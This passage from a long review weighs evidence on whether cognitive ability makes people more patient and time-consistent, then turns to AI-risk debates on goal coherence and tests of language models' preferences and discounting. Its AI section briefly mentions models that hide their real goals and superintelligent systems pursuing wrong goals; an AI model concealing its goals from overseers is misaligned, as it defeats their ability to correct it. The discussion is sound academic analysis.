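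*Taxing Executive Processes Does Not Necessarily Increase Impulsive Decision Making* (Franco-Watkins, Rickard and Pashler, 2010) later tested a heavier load. It had 53 people make choices both with and without a demanding second task, and concluded that taxing working memory is neither necessary nor sufficient to produce impulsive choices. Load can also make answers more random in tasks that don't involve delay. In the learning experiment in *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, participants under load responded less to the difference in value between their two options.

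Other experiments do find more discounting under cognitive load. *Working Memory Depletion Affects Intertemporal Choice Among Internet Addicts and Healthy Controls* reports steeper discounting with a harder memory task in both groups. In *Working memory and decision making in children with ADHD*, children chose delayed rewards less often as the memory load increased, and the effect was larger among children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. If load made people answer at random, the same pattern would appear in any group that mostly waits when undistracted. Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi reviewed this research in 2015 and ran new experiments in which people memorised digits. Load made participants more impatient about money but also worse at maths problems, so poorer arithmetic could be part of the reason for their impatience.

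Cognitive load may affect choices about food differently from choices about money. Benjamin and Shapiro describe a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin in which people under load chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often. The effect disappeared when people saw photographs instead of the desserts. Random answers alone cannot easily explain why the photographs mattered. Perhaps working memory helps people resist a temptation in front of them, which a list of payments rarely provides. The experiment tests self-control more directly than most choices about money do, but it does not show people abandoning an earlier plan.

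### Training working memory

The effects of a few minutes of distraction may differ from those of a lasting difference in ability. Training offers a better comparison if it permanently improves working memory. NEJM Clinician describes a training experiment that Warren Bickel and colleagues published in 2011, with 27 patients in treatment for stimulant misuse. The patients practised exercises such as repeating digits forwards and backwards. Those in the active group earned money for their own performance, while each control patient was paid according to the performance of someone in the active group. After the training, discounting had fallen in the active group but not in the control group.

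An experiment with about 13 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is larger than one standard deviation. A significant result from such a small sample probably overstates the true effect. People who misuse stimulants also tend to discount future rewards steeply, so they have more room to improve than most people.

A larger trial did not repeat the result. In 2015, Olga Rass and colleagues assigned 56 patients on methadone treatment to 25 sessions of memory training or a control programme. The trained patients improved on some tests of working memory, but their discounting of real or hypothetical rewards did not change significantly compared with the control group's. The trial could have missed a moderate effect, but it suggests that people can get better at memory tasks without becoming noticeably more patient.

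In *Exploring the impacts of implicit context association and arithmetic booster*, people discounted less steeply after a working memory task than before it. The memory group had only 21 members, and a single task is more likely to change people's frame of mind than to raise their ability. The result also fits poorly with a simple account of limited mental resources, which would predict that a demanding task makes people more impatient.

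Ability also changes without training. James, Boyle and colleagues (2015) gave 455 older people without dementia a set of 19 cognitive tests every year (*Cognitive Decline Is Associated with Risk Aversion and Temporal Discounting*). Those whose abilities had declined faster discounted delayed rewards more steeply. Because the study tracked decline, lifelong differences in ability and schooling are less likely to explain the result. But failing health could impair thinking and also give people a reason to want their money sooner.

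### Schooling and lessons in patience

Schooling is a much larger intervention than a few weeks of memory exercises, and it can raise scores on ability tests. In an early paper, *Does Cognitive Ability Reduce Psychological Bias?*, Shapiro and Benjamin found that measures of school quality predicted better financial decisions. But better schools tend to have richer pupils, so a fair test must assign schooling at random.

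A public university in Mexico City used a lottery to choose among its applicants. Francisco Perez-Arce surveyed them about two years later and found that those who had won a place had more education on average and made more patient choices. Winners and losers should have been alike before the lottery, so admission to the university is a plausible cause. Admission could have made students more patient by increasing their knowledge and perhaps their general ability, by having them spend years working towards a distant reward, or by raising the income they could expect. The lottery results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

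In a study published in 2018, Sule Alan and Seda Ertac tested a more specific programme in Turkish primary schools. Teachers in randomly chosen schools taught children to imagine their future selves and consider the later consequences of their choices. These children then made more patient choices about real rewards than children in other schools, and the difference was still present almost three years later. Because the lessons aimed to change a habit of thought rather than intelligence, the results show that patience can be taught, but not that more intelligent children are patient because of their intelligence.

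The Turkish programme and the Mexican lottery are better evidence that patience can be increased than any of the working-memory experiments, but neither isolates cognitive ability. A convincing test would raise ability without also teaching people to think about the future, confirm the gain on tests unlike the training, and then measure patience. The trial with methadone patients came closest to this design and found no clear effect. There is even less evidence on time consistency, because these experiments measured how patiently people chose, not whether they kept to a plan when its date arrived. The experiments therefore do not show that raising cognitive resources makes people more time-consistent, and they provide only weak evidence that it makes them more patient.

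## Impatience that may be error rather than preference

When people answer a choice list while remembering digits, random answers can make them look impatient even if their preferences have not changed. People with lower test scores will also appear less patient than they are if they make more mistakes and mistakes on the list they are given tend to favour the sooner payment. The clearest demonstration of this kind of bias comes from choices about risk.

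### One ability test and two opposite results

The studies of German adults, Chilean students and American truck drivers all reported that people with lower ability were more reluctant to gamble. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, argue that random errors may explain this pattern. They invited a random sample of Danish adults to an online experiment, and about 11% took part. According to the 2013 working paper, 2,334 people completed one choice list, and 1,396 of them completed another about a year later.

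Each list had ten rows, and each row offered a safer and a riskier gamble on a coin toss. The safer gamble stayed the same, while the top prize of the riskier one grew from row to row. The sums are in Danish crowns.

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble, first row | Riskier gamble, last row | Where a risk-neutral person switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 30 or 50 | 5 or 60 | 5 or 220 | Row 3 |
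| Second list | 25 or 45 | 5 or 40 | 5 or 215 | Row 6 |

A risk-neutral person cares only about average winnings, and so makes two safe choices on the first list. Now suppose that someone with the same attitude answers at random in a share e of the rows, choosing the safer gamble half the time in those rows. The expected number of safe choices is

2 × (1 − e/2) + 8 × (e/2) = 2 + 3e

If e is 20%, this comes to 2.6, so the person appears to dislike risk. On the second list, errors can have the opposite effect. A fairly cautious person who would make seven safe choices without errors makes 7 − 2e with them, or 6.6 when e is 20%, and so appears less cautious than he is.

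Andersson and colleagues measured ability with 20 visual pattern problems. Scores correlated at −0.073 with the number of safe choices on the first list and at 0.114 with the number on the second, and both results are unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 905 people with usable answers to both lists, the correlations were −0.120 and 0.084. More able people cannot be both more and less averse to risk than others, so the lists themselves must have contributed to at least one of these results. In a model that let the amount of random error vary with ability, more able people made fewer errors, and ability was no longer significantly related to risk aversion.

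These correlations are weak, but so are the ones between ability and patience. The correlation was 0.12 in Frederick's study and −0.124 in the German study, which measured impatience. Errors can therefore produce correlations of roughly the size that researchers have attributed to differences in preferences.

Errors on choice lists may not explain every finding about risk. Dohmen and colleagues also asked their German participants to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. People with higher ability gave higher ratings, even though this question didn't use a choice list. The researchers had no similar question about patience.

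### The same bias in choices about time

Andersson and colleagues did not measure patience, but their argument applies to any choice list. The German list had 20 rows, with annual returns from 2.5% to 50%, so the average row offered 26.25%. If a person switches at the right row most of the time but picks a row at random with probability p, the average return that the person appears to require is

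(1 − p) × true required return + p × 26.25%

| True required return | With 10% random picks | With 30% random picks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| 27.5% | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| 40% | 38.6% | 35.9% |

Suppose that less able people pick at random 30% of the time and more able people 10% of the time. The less able would look more impatient than the more able if everyone truly required a 10% return to wait, but more patient if everyone required 40%.

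The median German participant required a return of between 27.5% and 30%, close to the middle of the list. Random picks would hardly have changed the typical answer, so they are a poor explanation for the relation between ability and patience in that study. A random pick could only have made the people who refused even a 50% return look more patient.

The interview procedure further weakens this explanation. Because the interviewer filled in the remaining rows once a person first chose to wait, one mistaken choice to wait could end the list early. Someone who truly requires 30%, but gives the wrong answer in 5% of rows and never corrects it, would on average switch at about row 9 instead of row 12 and appear to require only 23%. Dohmen and colleagues similarly point out that people who mistakenly thought the computer would pick a column instead of a row would lean towards the later payments,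 which were always larger.

Some mistakes make people look more patient, but someone who stops listening and keeps repeating "today" will look extremely impatient. So although the German result is hard to attribute to random picks, a habit of giving the same answer could have contributed to it.

Random answers cannot explain the largest gap in patience that Frederick found between high and low scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test. When he offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 60% of high scorers chose to wait. If low scorers had the same preferences but sometimes answered at random, between 50% and 60% of them would have waited, but only 35% did. For the choice between $100 now and $140 next year, random answers would have made low scorers look more patient than high scorers, since only 37% of high scorers waited.

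The Chilean study is more vulnerable because one of its main measures was the share of students who were patient in all six rows. A perfectly patient student who answers 10% of rows at random will choose impatiently in 5% of rows on average, and so has a 74% chance of being patient in all six. With 30% random answers, the chance falls to 38%. Even if all students were equally patient, differences in carelessness could therefore produce a larger gap than the study found between students of high and low ability.

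### Avoiding what is hard to judge

Burks and colleagues propose a theory in which errors systematically favour the sooner payment. They assume that people perceive the value of an option with some noise, and that the noise is greater for more complex options. Ten dollars in two weeks is more complex than ten dollars now, because many things could happen in the meantime. They also assume that people dislike options they perceive imprecisely, and that noise increases faster with complexity for people of lower ability.

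Suppose two drivers would both value $80 in nine days at $76 today if they judged it perfectly. One can estimate its value to within $4 and the other only to within $12, and each subtracts half of their margin of error as a precaution. The first will take any immediate sum above $74 instead, and the second any sum above $70. The second looks less patient, though both care equally about money in nine days.

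The same precaution can look like present bias. A person who finds delayed payments hard to judge marks down every later payment but not an immediate one, so they give up more money to get the earlier payment when it is available now. The theory therefore predicts that ability will be related to both beta and delta. It also predicts that more able people will make fewer contradictory choices. Burks and colleagues found both patterns among the drivers.

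The drivers' choices about losses fit the theory less well. If less able people avoid whatever they perceive imprecisely, they should avoid gambles over both gains and losses. The less able drivers did avoid gambles that offered gains, but when the alternative was a small certain loss, they were more likely than abler drivers to gamble, even when the gamble had the larger expected loss. To account for this, Burks and colleagues suggest that less able people simplify gambles, or are too optimistic or pessimistic about them.

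Random error is another possible explanation. Andersson and colleagues point out that mistakes on two of the drivers' lists would have made people seem more risk-averse, while mistakes on the list with losses would have made them seem less so. The relation between ability and risk aversion changed direction in the same way. They add that people may treat losses differently for other reasons, so this comparison is weaker evidence than their own experiment.

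The two accounts also differ on whether less able people's impatience is a mistake. A driver who ticks the wrong box has failed to get what he wants, but one who avoids delayed payments because he knows he judges them poorly may be acting sensibly. Explaining what the later payment is worth could change either driver's choice. It should have little effect on someone who just cares less about next week.

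### Perfect patience with poor foresight

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson show in *Myopia and Discounting* that someone who does not discount the future can still behave as if she did. In their model, she has to estimate how much she will value a reward t periods from now, whose true value is u. She knows from experience that values of this kind average zero, with a variance of σ². When she imagines the reward, she gets an impression s = u + e, where e is random error with mean zero and variance tν². The variance grows with t because more distant rewards are harder to imagine.

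A careful person will not take such an impression at face value. An unusually high impression is partly the result of a high true value and partly of a lucky error, so she should move her estimate towards the average. If both u and e follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is

s × σ² / (σ² + tν²) = s / (1 + at), where a = ν² / σ²

Because the errors average zero, the average estimate of a reward with true value u is u / (1 + at). This is the hyperbolic formula that psychologists use for delay discounting, with a in place of k. Here, though, a measures the quality of a person's foresight, not how much she cares about the future.

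Suppose more able people foresee rewards more precisely, with an *a* of 0.05, compared with 0.2 for others. The table shows the share of a reward's true value that each group would estimate on average, and the discount per period that an observer would infer.

| | One period away | Ten periods away | Apparent discount per period, over one period | Apparent discount per period, over ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
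| a = 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| a = 0.2 | 83% | 33% | 16.7% | 10.4% |

Both people are perfectly patient, but the one with poorer foresight appears to discount the first period more than three times as heavily as the other. The apparent discount also falls for periods further in the future, which economists often take as a sign of time inconsistency.

Poor foresight can also make people reverse their plans. Suppose one reward is worth 100 and another, available one period later, is worth 115. Four periods before the first reward is due, a person with poor foresight (*a* = 0.2) values them on average at 56 and 57.5, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the first reward is due, she values them at 100 and 96 and takes the smaller one. A person with better foresight (*a* = 0.05) waits in both cases. In this model, higher ability could therefore produce both more patience and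 more time-consistent choices, even if people's preferences are the same.

These reversals happen because the person can see the rewards better later, not because she lacks self-control. She trusts her later judgement more, so she would not pay for a contract that forces her to wait. Someone with present bias who foresees a reversal would pay for such a contract. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) point out in *Complexity and Time* that people buy these contracts less often than models of present bias imply, but that may be because some people with present bias fail to foresee their reversals.

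The result also depends on rewards of this kind having an average value of zero. If they are usually worth 50, poor foresight moves the estimate towards 50. With an a of 0.2, a reward ten periods away that is really worth 20 would then seem to be worth about 40. The model also seems better suited to a holiday or a new job than to a choice list that prints the later sum. A person may not know what $120 will do for her next week, but she has little reason to find that much harder to judge than what $100 will do for her today.

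### Discounting with no delay

In *Complexity and Time* (2025), Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested whether people would show the usual pattern of discounting in choices that do not involve the future. They compared ordinary choices between payments at different dates with choices that require similar arithmetic but have no delay.

In the 2024 version, Enke and colleagues describe how they recruited 500 people online to make both kinds of choice. In the ordinary choices, which were hypothetical, participants compared a later payment, such as $50 in 12 months, with smaller sums available sooner. The delays ranged from a week to seven years. In the matching choices, participants valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time. Any money they won from these choices arrived immediately. The correct value is

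50 × 0.96¹² ≈ $31

Anyone who gives a different value, apart from rounding, has made a mistake. Present bias, distrust of the experimenter and a shortage of cash cannot affect the answer.

The pattern was nevertheless much the same. People undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. In the ordinary choices, people's apparent annual discount rate fell by about 5.8 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the choices without a delay, it fell by about 5.1 points for every 12 additional times the payment shrank. These figures make the decline without a delay 89% as steep as the decline with one, although the text of the study gives 86%.

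The middle of a choice list helps to explain this. For a $50 payment, the options ran from $50 down to $2, with an average of $26. Suppose again that a person picks a random row 30% of the time. A payment that has shrunk once is worth $48, but the person's average answer is

0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 26 ≈ $41

The payment shrinks by 4% at each step, but the average answer after one step implies a 17% discount. After 84 steps, the payment is worth only $1.62, but the average answer is about $9, which implies a discount of 2% per step. Random picks alone make the discount look steep at first and gentle later. Enke and colleagues' broader explanation is that people find it hard to combine a sum with a number of steps, so they respond too little to the number of steps.

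When the researchers fitted the beta-delta model to the choices without a delay, they estimated delta correctly at 0.96 but estimated beta at 0.85. The correct beta was 1, because nothing was delayed. An economist who saw only these estimates would conclude that people were strongly present-biased.

The truck drivers' estimated betas may contain the same error, because their lists had different waits. If less able drivers responded less to the length of a wait, they would have lower estimated betas without being more present-biased.

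Participants who put a low value on shrunken payments also tended to put a low value on delayed ones, with a correlation of 0.34 after controlling for the number of steps and the length of the delay. A shrunken payment had the same correct value for everyone, so differences in how participants valued it must come from mistakes. Enke and colleagues conclude that the same mistakes affect choices about time.

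They do not report scores on an ability test, so the connection to cognitive ability is an inference. If less able people respond less to the length of a delay, they should look too impatient over short delays and too patient over long ones. Frederick's results partly fit this prediction, since the gap between low and high scorers was much wider for a wait of one month than for one of ten years. Treating one month as if it were much longer could also explain why most low scorers refused the $3,800, whereas random answers could not. But if low scorers were otherwise just as patient as high scorers, the gap should have reversed over a long enough delay, and it never clearly did.

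### People who doubt their own answers

Enke and colleagues also asked 645 other participants how certain they were that the value they had given for a delayed payment was right. They call this doubt about one's own valuation "cognitive uncertainty". It is separate from doubt about whether the payment will arrive, and they used a comprehension question to check that participants understood the difference.

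People expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers. They answered two of the lists twice, and 60% of the repeated answers differed from the originals. Between delays of one month and seven years, the apparent annual discount rate roughly halved in answers given without doubt and fell by a factor of 4.5 in the others. The estimated beta was 0.87 for answers without doubt and 0.72 for the others.

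These payments were hypothetical, so the researchers repeated the test with 500 people who could win food delivery vouchers. Each voucher was valid for only seven days, which made it harder to save than money. The result was similar, with a beta of 0.95 for certain answers and 0.85 for uncertain ones.

Doubt also increased with the length of the delay, as Gabaix and Laibson's model assumes errors in foresight do. It more than doubled between delays of under a month and those of seven years, but hardly rose after the first year or two. The spread of people's answers increased in much the same way when payments were shrunk instead of delayed, which is harder to reconcile with the model because those choices required no foresight.

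A correlation between doubt and impatience does not show which causes the other, so the researchers made the questions harder for another 302 people. Some saw dollar amounts written as calculations, such as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12 for $40, and others saw dates written this way. They had 25 seconds to answer. Average doubt rose from 22% to 35%, and the apparent discount rate fell faster as the delay grew. Difficulty can therefore cause the pattern, though few real decisions about money require this kind of arithmetic.

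If people suspect their impatience is a mistake, they should be willing to correct it. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone who is sure she wants the money now has little reason to take such advice. But people who doubt themselves may follow any expert, including one who recommends the wrong choice.

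### Present bias that these errors do not explain

Responding too little to the length of a delay cannot explain why people change their choice when the length stays the same. Enke and colleagues therefore also compared choices involving waits of the same length, one starting today and the other several months later. When the wait started later, the apparent annual discount rate was about 4 percentage points lower. In the matching choices without a delay, it was about 4 points higher. The drop in the choices with a delay was no larger among people with more doubt or when the questions were harder.

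This suggests that some present bias about money is real, but much weaker than estimates based on the overall shape of discounting imply. The evidence about time consistency is still indirect, because nobody chose again when the earlier payment fell due.

To find out whether ability is related to this kind of present bias, researchers need to compare people's answers to lists with the same wait. The truck drivers' lists did not allow this. The second class of Chilean students answered two such lists, but there were too few of them for a clear result.

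Evidence from choices about food and effort is harder to dismiss as error. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, the share of unhealthy snacks rose from 51% when people chose in advance to 83% when they chose on the spot. If their preferences had stayed the same, random choices on either occasion could only have moved the share towards 50%. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found more present bias for unpleasant work than for money. Both experiments observed choices on two dates, so they test time consistency more directly than a single choice list does.

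Enke and colleagues accept that present bias is stronger for such rewards than for money, but suggest that choices about consumption may be just as complex and that errors could affect those estimates too. That is plausible when people divide hours of work between two dates, since they have to weigh several quantities, but less so when they choose between an apple and a chocolate bar. Neither experiment shows whether people with higher ability were less likely to change their minds.

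### Objections to the no-delay method

Similar answers to two questions can have different causes. A participant may multiply by 0.96 several times, or guess at the result, when valuing a shrunken payment, but think about rent or a holiday when valuing a delayed one. Either way of thinking could produce a discount that is steep at first and shallower later. The main evidence against this objection is the correlation of 0.34, which Enke and colleagues say is about as strong as the correlation between the same people's answers to identical choice lists several months apart.

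However, the format could create part of that correlation. Someone who tends to switch early on any list would give low values to both shrunken and delayed payments. People also answered both sets of questions, and some may have carried a rule from one set to the other. The researchers avoided this problem when comparing the overall patterns by using only the set each person saw first, but they could not avoid it when calculating the correlation, which requires each person's answers to both sets.

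Some participants may also have misunderstood the word "shrunk", which has no everyday meaning for money. If so, answers to the unfamiliar questions would contain more errors than ordinary choices about time, and would overstate how much of the ordinary pattern comes from error. The results on doubt and repeated answers avoid this problem because they come from ordinary choices about delayed payments.

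Enke and colleagues estimate that errors account for at least 90% of the fall in the apparent discount rate over longer delays (85% in an earlier version), because the fall was only a tenth as large in answers with no doubt and no inconsistency. But some of those answers may still be errors, since people who always wait, or never do, will give the same answers twice however carelessly they choose. People who feel certain may also have different preferences from others. The researchers' best reply is that the same person's answers showed the usual pattern more strongly when that person was less sure of them.

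Even if errors explain most of the pattern across delays, they need not explain why more able people are more patient. Suppose that ability predicts patience only because it reduces the mistakes that people make with shrunken payments. The correlation between ability and patience would then be the correlation between ability and those mistakes, multiplied by the correlation between the mistakes and patience. To produce the average of 0.23 from the 2008 meta-analysis, ability would need a correlation with the mistakes of

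0.23 / 0.34 ≈ 0.68

The required correlation with ability is higher than most correlations between two different mental tests. But single answers are noisy, and a person's average over many questions would better measure their tendency to make mistakes. If those averages correlated at 0.6 with patience, they would need to correlate at only 0.38 with ability, which is plausible. Researchers could settle this by giving an ability test to people who answer questions both with and without a delay, then checking whether ability still predicts patience among people who make similar mistakes when there is no delay.

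## Language models and the claim that intelligence brings coherent goals

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether more intelligent systems will pursue their goals more coherently. "Coherence" has several meanings in this debate, and few match either patience or time consistency. The evidence comes partly from theory and partly from tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Some of these tests offer models a choice between money now and more money later, much as psychologists do with people.

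### The case that intelligence brings coherence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He explained the reasoning in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Whatever a system's goal, it can usually achieve more of it by improving its own software. But a careless change could alter the goal, so the system has a reason to state the goal explicitly and protect it. It also has a reason to remove contradictions from its preferences, because they can make it waste resources.

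Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. As Omohundro presents it, the expected utility theorem implies that an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it maximised the average value of some utility function. Rivals in markets and in nature already exploit inconsistent behaviour, but only the weaknesses they have found. A self-improving system could look for all of its own weaknesses and remove those that are easy enough to fix.

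The same reasoning applies to reversed plans. Suppose that Ben, who has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1 a week, is due to receive $100 in week 4. Today he would pay up to $14 to exchange it for $120 in week 5, and in week 4 he would pay up to $16 to change back. A trader who charges $5 for each exchange leaves him with his original $100, less $10 in fees. Anna, with her delta of 0.8 and no present bias, is far less patient about future weeks, but the trader cannot exploit her because she never reverses her choice. The argument therefore gives an intelligent system a reason to be time-consistent but not to be patient. Even the case for time consistency is incomplete, because Ben could also protect himself by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first.

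This view rests on a theorem and an analogy with competition. Omohundro's talk cites no research on human discounting, and its only statistic about people is the size of the self-improvement industry, $8 billion. A later assessment, *AI prediction case study 5*, defends part of the thesis. It finds strong support for the claim that an ordinary AI design could develop these tendencies, but considers further assumptions necessary to show that most designs very likely would.

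### The hot mess theory

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes instead that more intelligent systems pursue goals less coherently, a view he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argues that humans seem to be the cleverest animals, yet they sabotage themselves and change their goals. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing some other goal, and small changes in wording can change what they do. Acting only to maximise one utility function is a strong constraint on any system, and he expects it to be harder to satisfy as systems become more complex.

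To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, all without knowing his hypothesis. The coherence question had three versions: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Among living things, organisations and machine-learning models, each taken as a separate group, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

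Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and he accepts that a clever animal may look incoherent only because people don't understand what it is doing. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the theory, says his question also mixes at least two ideas. For instance, a university that consistently pursues teaching, research and prestige has several aims but does not necessarily undermine itself.

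Sohl-Dickstein does not cite data on human discounting either. He writes that it is unclear whether smarter people behave more coherently. His survey collected opinions about famous people, not records of their choices.

Sohl-Dickstein concludes that a superintelligent system is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reconstructs the argument so that it implies weaker agents are safe from more powerful ones. Humans harm less intelligent animals all the time, so at least one premise of that reconstruction must be false. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. If capability rises from 100 to 1,000 while that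 fraction falls from 50% to 20%, effective capability still quadruples, from 50 to 200.

### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models of different sizes to choose between pairs of outcomes. They treated preferences as coherent if they were transitive, meaning that a model which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Random choices would produce a circle like the one in Omohundro's example in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The probability of a circle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest.

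The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Their method allows for noise by giving every outcome an average utility, μ, and a standard deviation, σ:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If A has an average utility of 1 and B has an average utility of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose A about 92% of the time. The fitted functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

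These results support the first half of Omohundro's claim, that abler systems act more as if they had a utility function, although size is only a rough measure of ability. They correspond to choice consistency in people. Ben's preferences are transitive both today and in week 4, so he would pass this test on any single day and fail only if it compared his preferences across the two days.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports tests that systematically varied the content of the statements models had to compare, and concludes that current models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had claimed. A model's coherence seemed to depend more on whether it reasoned before answering than on its size.

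### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

Sohl-Dickstein returned to his theory with four co-authors, using the behaviour of models instead of opinions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when they average over many attempts at the same task, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another:

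error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model always goes wrong in the same way, as a system with a consistent but mistaken goal might. A score of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but variance accounted for a much larger share of their error. This comparison does not show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because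 a model may reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that improves a solution step by step. Larger models learned to aim at the right solution faster than they learned to do so reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that size alone will probably not eliminate incoherent errors. They regard the result for longer tasks as their most robust finding.

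Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.04, while a larger one has 0.01 and 0.02. The larger model varies half as much between attempts, but its error-incoherence is 67%, compared with 40% for the small one. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high score is therefore not reassuring when a model hardly ever fails, and that a rock would count as extremely coherent. The critique also argues that the "Hot Mess" paper leaves out models that hide their real goals. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that they can calculate bias only for tasks with a known correct result.

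These findings are compatible with the evidence that larger models have more transitive preferences, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still carry out a long programming task differently each time. Neither measure of coherence tests patience or whether a model later abandons a plan it has adopted.

### Money now or later

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured the patience of 16 language models. In each question, a model chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year wait, the later sum ranged from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and collected 4,800 answers per model.

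A perfectly consistent model would take the $100 until the later sum reached a certain level, and then always wait. Fish and colleagues estimated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. They also calculated a reliability score, which is 1 if every answer fits that rate and falls as the answers depart from it. This score is their measure of coherence, a form of choice consistency. They report a rate for every model, including those with low reliability.

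In the table, a lower rate means more patience. The accuracy column comes from a second test, in which the researchers told the model what interest rate the user wanted it to apply.

| Model | Overall rate | Reliability | Accuracy with a stated rate | Rate, 1 month | Rate, 1 year | Rate, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 97% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 98% | 12.1% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
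| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 99% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 98% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 99% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 100% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | – | 12.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 94% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 100% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
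| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 100% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 98% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 97% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 100% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 100% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 100% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 97% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.6% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet was both more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With continuous compounding, their one-year rates imply that the older model would wait a year for about $110 and the newer one for about $106. Across all 16 models, newer ones tended to have higher reliability, and release date explained about half of the variation. Patience improved less regularly. The choices of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest models in the study, implied about twice the interest rate of Gemini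 2.5 Pro. The newest models Fish and colleagues tested date from November 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

Poor arithmetic does not explain these differences. In the second test, the researchers stated rates from 1% to 20% and chose later sums close to the point where the answer should change. At 10% a year, $100 should grow in five years to

100 × e^(0.10 × 5) ≈ $165

A model that applied this rate correctly would refuse to wait for $164 but accept $166. Every model that took this test was right at least 94% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview almost always was. An inability to calculate the return is therefore unlikely to explain its apparent impatience, though it may still explain many results in people.

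Nine of the 16 models demanded their highest rate for the one-month wait. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models may discount hyperbolically, with a discount rate that falls as the delay grows. Fish and colleagues point out that a small fixed cost of waiting would produce a similar pattern. An extra 50 cents for any wait adds about 6 percentage points to the annual rate over one month but only about half a point over one year. The truck drivers' choice lists had the same ambiguity. Every question in *EconEvals* included an immediate payment, so the results concern patience and cannot isolate present bias.

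A language model should be easier than a person to test for time consistency. Unless its developer retrains it or its instructions change, it will answer a question about today and next week the same way every week, apart from random variation. Halevy calls this time invariance. If the model chose to wait between weeks 4 and 5 but not between today and next week, researchers could infer that it would reverse its plan when week 4 arrived. That inference is much riskier with people, and it would also fail for a model that remembered its earlier plan and took it into account.

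### Changing a model's patience

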